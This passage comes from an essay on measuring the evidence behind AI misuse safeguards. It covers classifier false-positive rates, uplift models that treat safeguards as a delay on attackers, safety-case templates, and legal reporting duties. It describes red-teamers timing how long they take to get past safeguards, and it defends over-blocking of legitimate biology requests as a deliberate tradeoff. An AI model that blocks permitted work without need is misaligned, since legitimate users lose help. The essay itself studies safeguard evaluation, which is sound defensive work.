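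Developers sometimes deliberately accept many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 knowing that its classifiers would send many legitimate biology requests to a less capable model, because it judged the possible harm from misuse to be worse. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more frequent blocking than Opus 5.

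Even a low error rate can affect many honest users when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 out of a million biology prompts are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 1.5% of the rest. It would block 9 dangerous prompts and about 15,000 harmless ones. It would also miss one dangerous prompt, so the 90% catch rate would offer little assurance if a single answer were enough to cause a catastrophe.

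*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates newer filters by counting serious weaknesses per thousand test queries and refusals during the first week of public use. Both measures are useful, but neither counts the people who succeed at a harmful task. A developer could learn more about how much a filter hinders legitimate users by introducing it to different groups at different times. Paskov and colleagues report a similar suggestion from a practitioner, who saw staggered releases as an underused source of experimental evidence.

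### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain the argument for as long as the system exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The first rests on the model lacking dangerous capabilities, and the second on safeguards that control them. In a three-arm trial, results from the unfiltered group provide evidence for the first kind, and results from the filtered group provide evidence for the second.

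*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not increase expected large-scale harm beyond a stated threshold. The claim allows some harmful outputs, provided they add little to the total risk.

The developer's argument has three main claims: the model could raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk low enough, and the safeguards will remain effective. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt lasts more than two weeks.

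To estimate the risk, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, by which they mean a set of equations and not an AI system. The expected annual damage is

R = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attempts),

where a is the number of attempts each year, D is the expected damage from one success, and p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has invested time t. Uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. (The printed equation for R with no model uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

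The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. The developer hires people to test the safeguards and records how much longer they take to get useful answers. The developer then assumes an attacker needs this extra time to reach the same chance of success. The delay lowers the risk because some attackers give up during it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 attempts a year, of which 40 last at least 60 days, including 5 that last at least 180. An attacker who lasts 60 days has a 1% chance of success with no model and a 5% chance with the unsafeguarded model. Safeguards postpone the 5% chance to day 180:

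| Setting | Calculation | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 × 1% | 0.4 |
| Model without safeguards | 40 × 5% | 2.0 |
| Model with safeguards, using only the delay | 5 × 5% | 0.25 |
| Model with safeguards, if the other 35 attackers do as well as with no model | 5 × 5% + 35 × 1% | 0.6 |

In the third row, the equation gives attackers facing strong safeguards a lower chance of success than they would have with no model, so the estimated uplift is negative. The equation assumes that attackers keep sending the same requests however long the delay. But in RAND's 2024 trial, teams whose model refused to answer went back to the internet. A developer could correct the problem by using the chance of success with no model as the minimum for the estimate, as in the last row.

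A trial can improve these estimates. Results from the internet-only group provide an estimate of p(t) without a model, and results from the unfiltered group provide one with the unsafeguarded model, though only for times up to the length of the trial. Results from the filtered group would directly measure the effect of the safeguards, which would test the assumption that they reduce risk only by slowing attackers down.

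A developer who wants a cautious estimate from the eight-week laboratory trial for such a calculation should start from the top of the confidence interval for the core tasks, a rise of 6.9 percentage points, not from the small drop that the trial measured. That estimate would still be based on supervised students' success on separate laboratory tasks, and experts would have to judge how it relates to success in an attack.

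Much of the rest of the argument also rests on judgement or on the developer's promises:

| Premise | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Helping novices along one route is the only way to exceed the threshold | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Experts' assessment |
| The testers are more capable than novice attackers | Their skills, pay, incentives and resources |
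| The uplift model doesn't underestimate risk | Experts' assessment of its assumptions and inputs |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's own procedures |

The premise about novices looks weakest for current models. Anthropic has written that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons, so a developer of a similar model would have to include experts in the calculation.

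Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With the example inputs, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't suit dangers that develop faster or for which a few answers are enough. They call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all the assumptions cautious.

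Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report makes a real argument of this kind, but without the numbers. It states that nobody can yet make confident quantitative claims about the risk of catastrophe from this kind of misuse. Anthropic therefore interpreted its standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way, and rejected the reading that safeguards must be 100% effective.

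The report depends on Anthropic's expectation that novices would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which a trial could test. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance, and it is unsure whether someone could quickly get a good plan from a model and carry it out alone. Researchers could randomly assign participants to have model access for either one day or eight weeks, and give everyone eight weeks to work on the task. If both groups did equally well, Anthropic's focus on prolonged use would be hard to defend.

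### The argument that a model is incapable

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the other kind of safety case, in which the developer argues that a model can't create an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. In the paper's example, which is about cyberattacks, the developer identifies possible attackers and targets, chooses test tasks that represent each threat, and reports how well people or automated systems perform those tasks with the model.

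In the template, "cannot uplift" means that the model can't raise a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity expertise to the level of the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice. Someone could improve considerably with the model's help and still remain below that level, so a trial that found a statistically significant average effect would not necessarily refute the claim.

Human uplift trials are one of several tests the template allows. Goemans and colleagues also want automated tests, because an attacker could build an AI agent that is more capable than the attacker would be with a chatbot. They warn that a lack of reliable human data weakens the argument, since volunteers may not share real attackers' motives or constraints.

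Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they avoid numerical limits on risk, which they think nobody can currently evaluate reliably. They assume some premises without evidence, including that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks. They suggest assigning a probability to each claim in future. The overall probability could be low, because if an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%.

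Goemans and colleagues state that their template "does not guarantee safety". The template also stops being useful once a model has the capability in question. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, so the safety argument is mainly about the safeguards rather than the model's limits.

### Legal requirements for evidence

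The main laws on advanced AI require evaluations and reports rather than a proof about every output. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most advanced models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to report safety evaluations publicly.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. To follow it, developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. The Code lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method, along with benchmarks and red-teaming.

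SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to summarize their risk assessments when they release new models. A developer could include an uplift trial in that summary, but a duty to report results doesn't determine how many participants the trial must have or how much uplift is too much.
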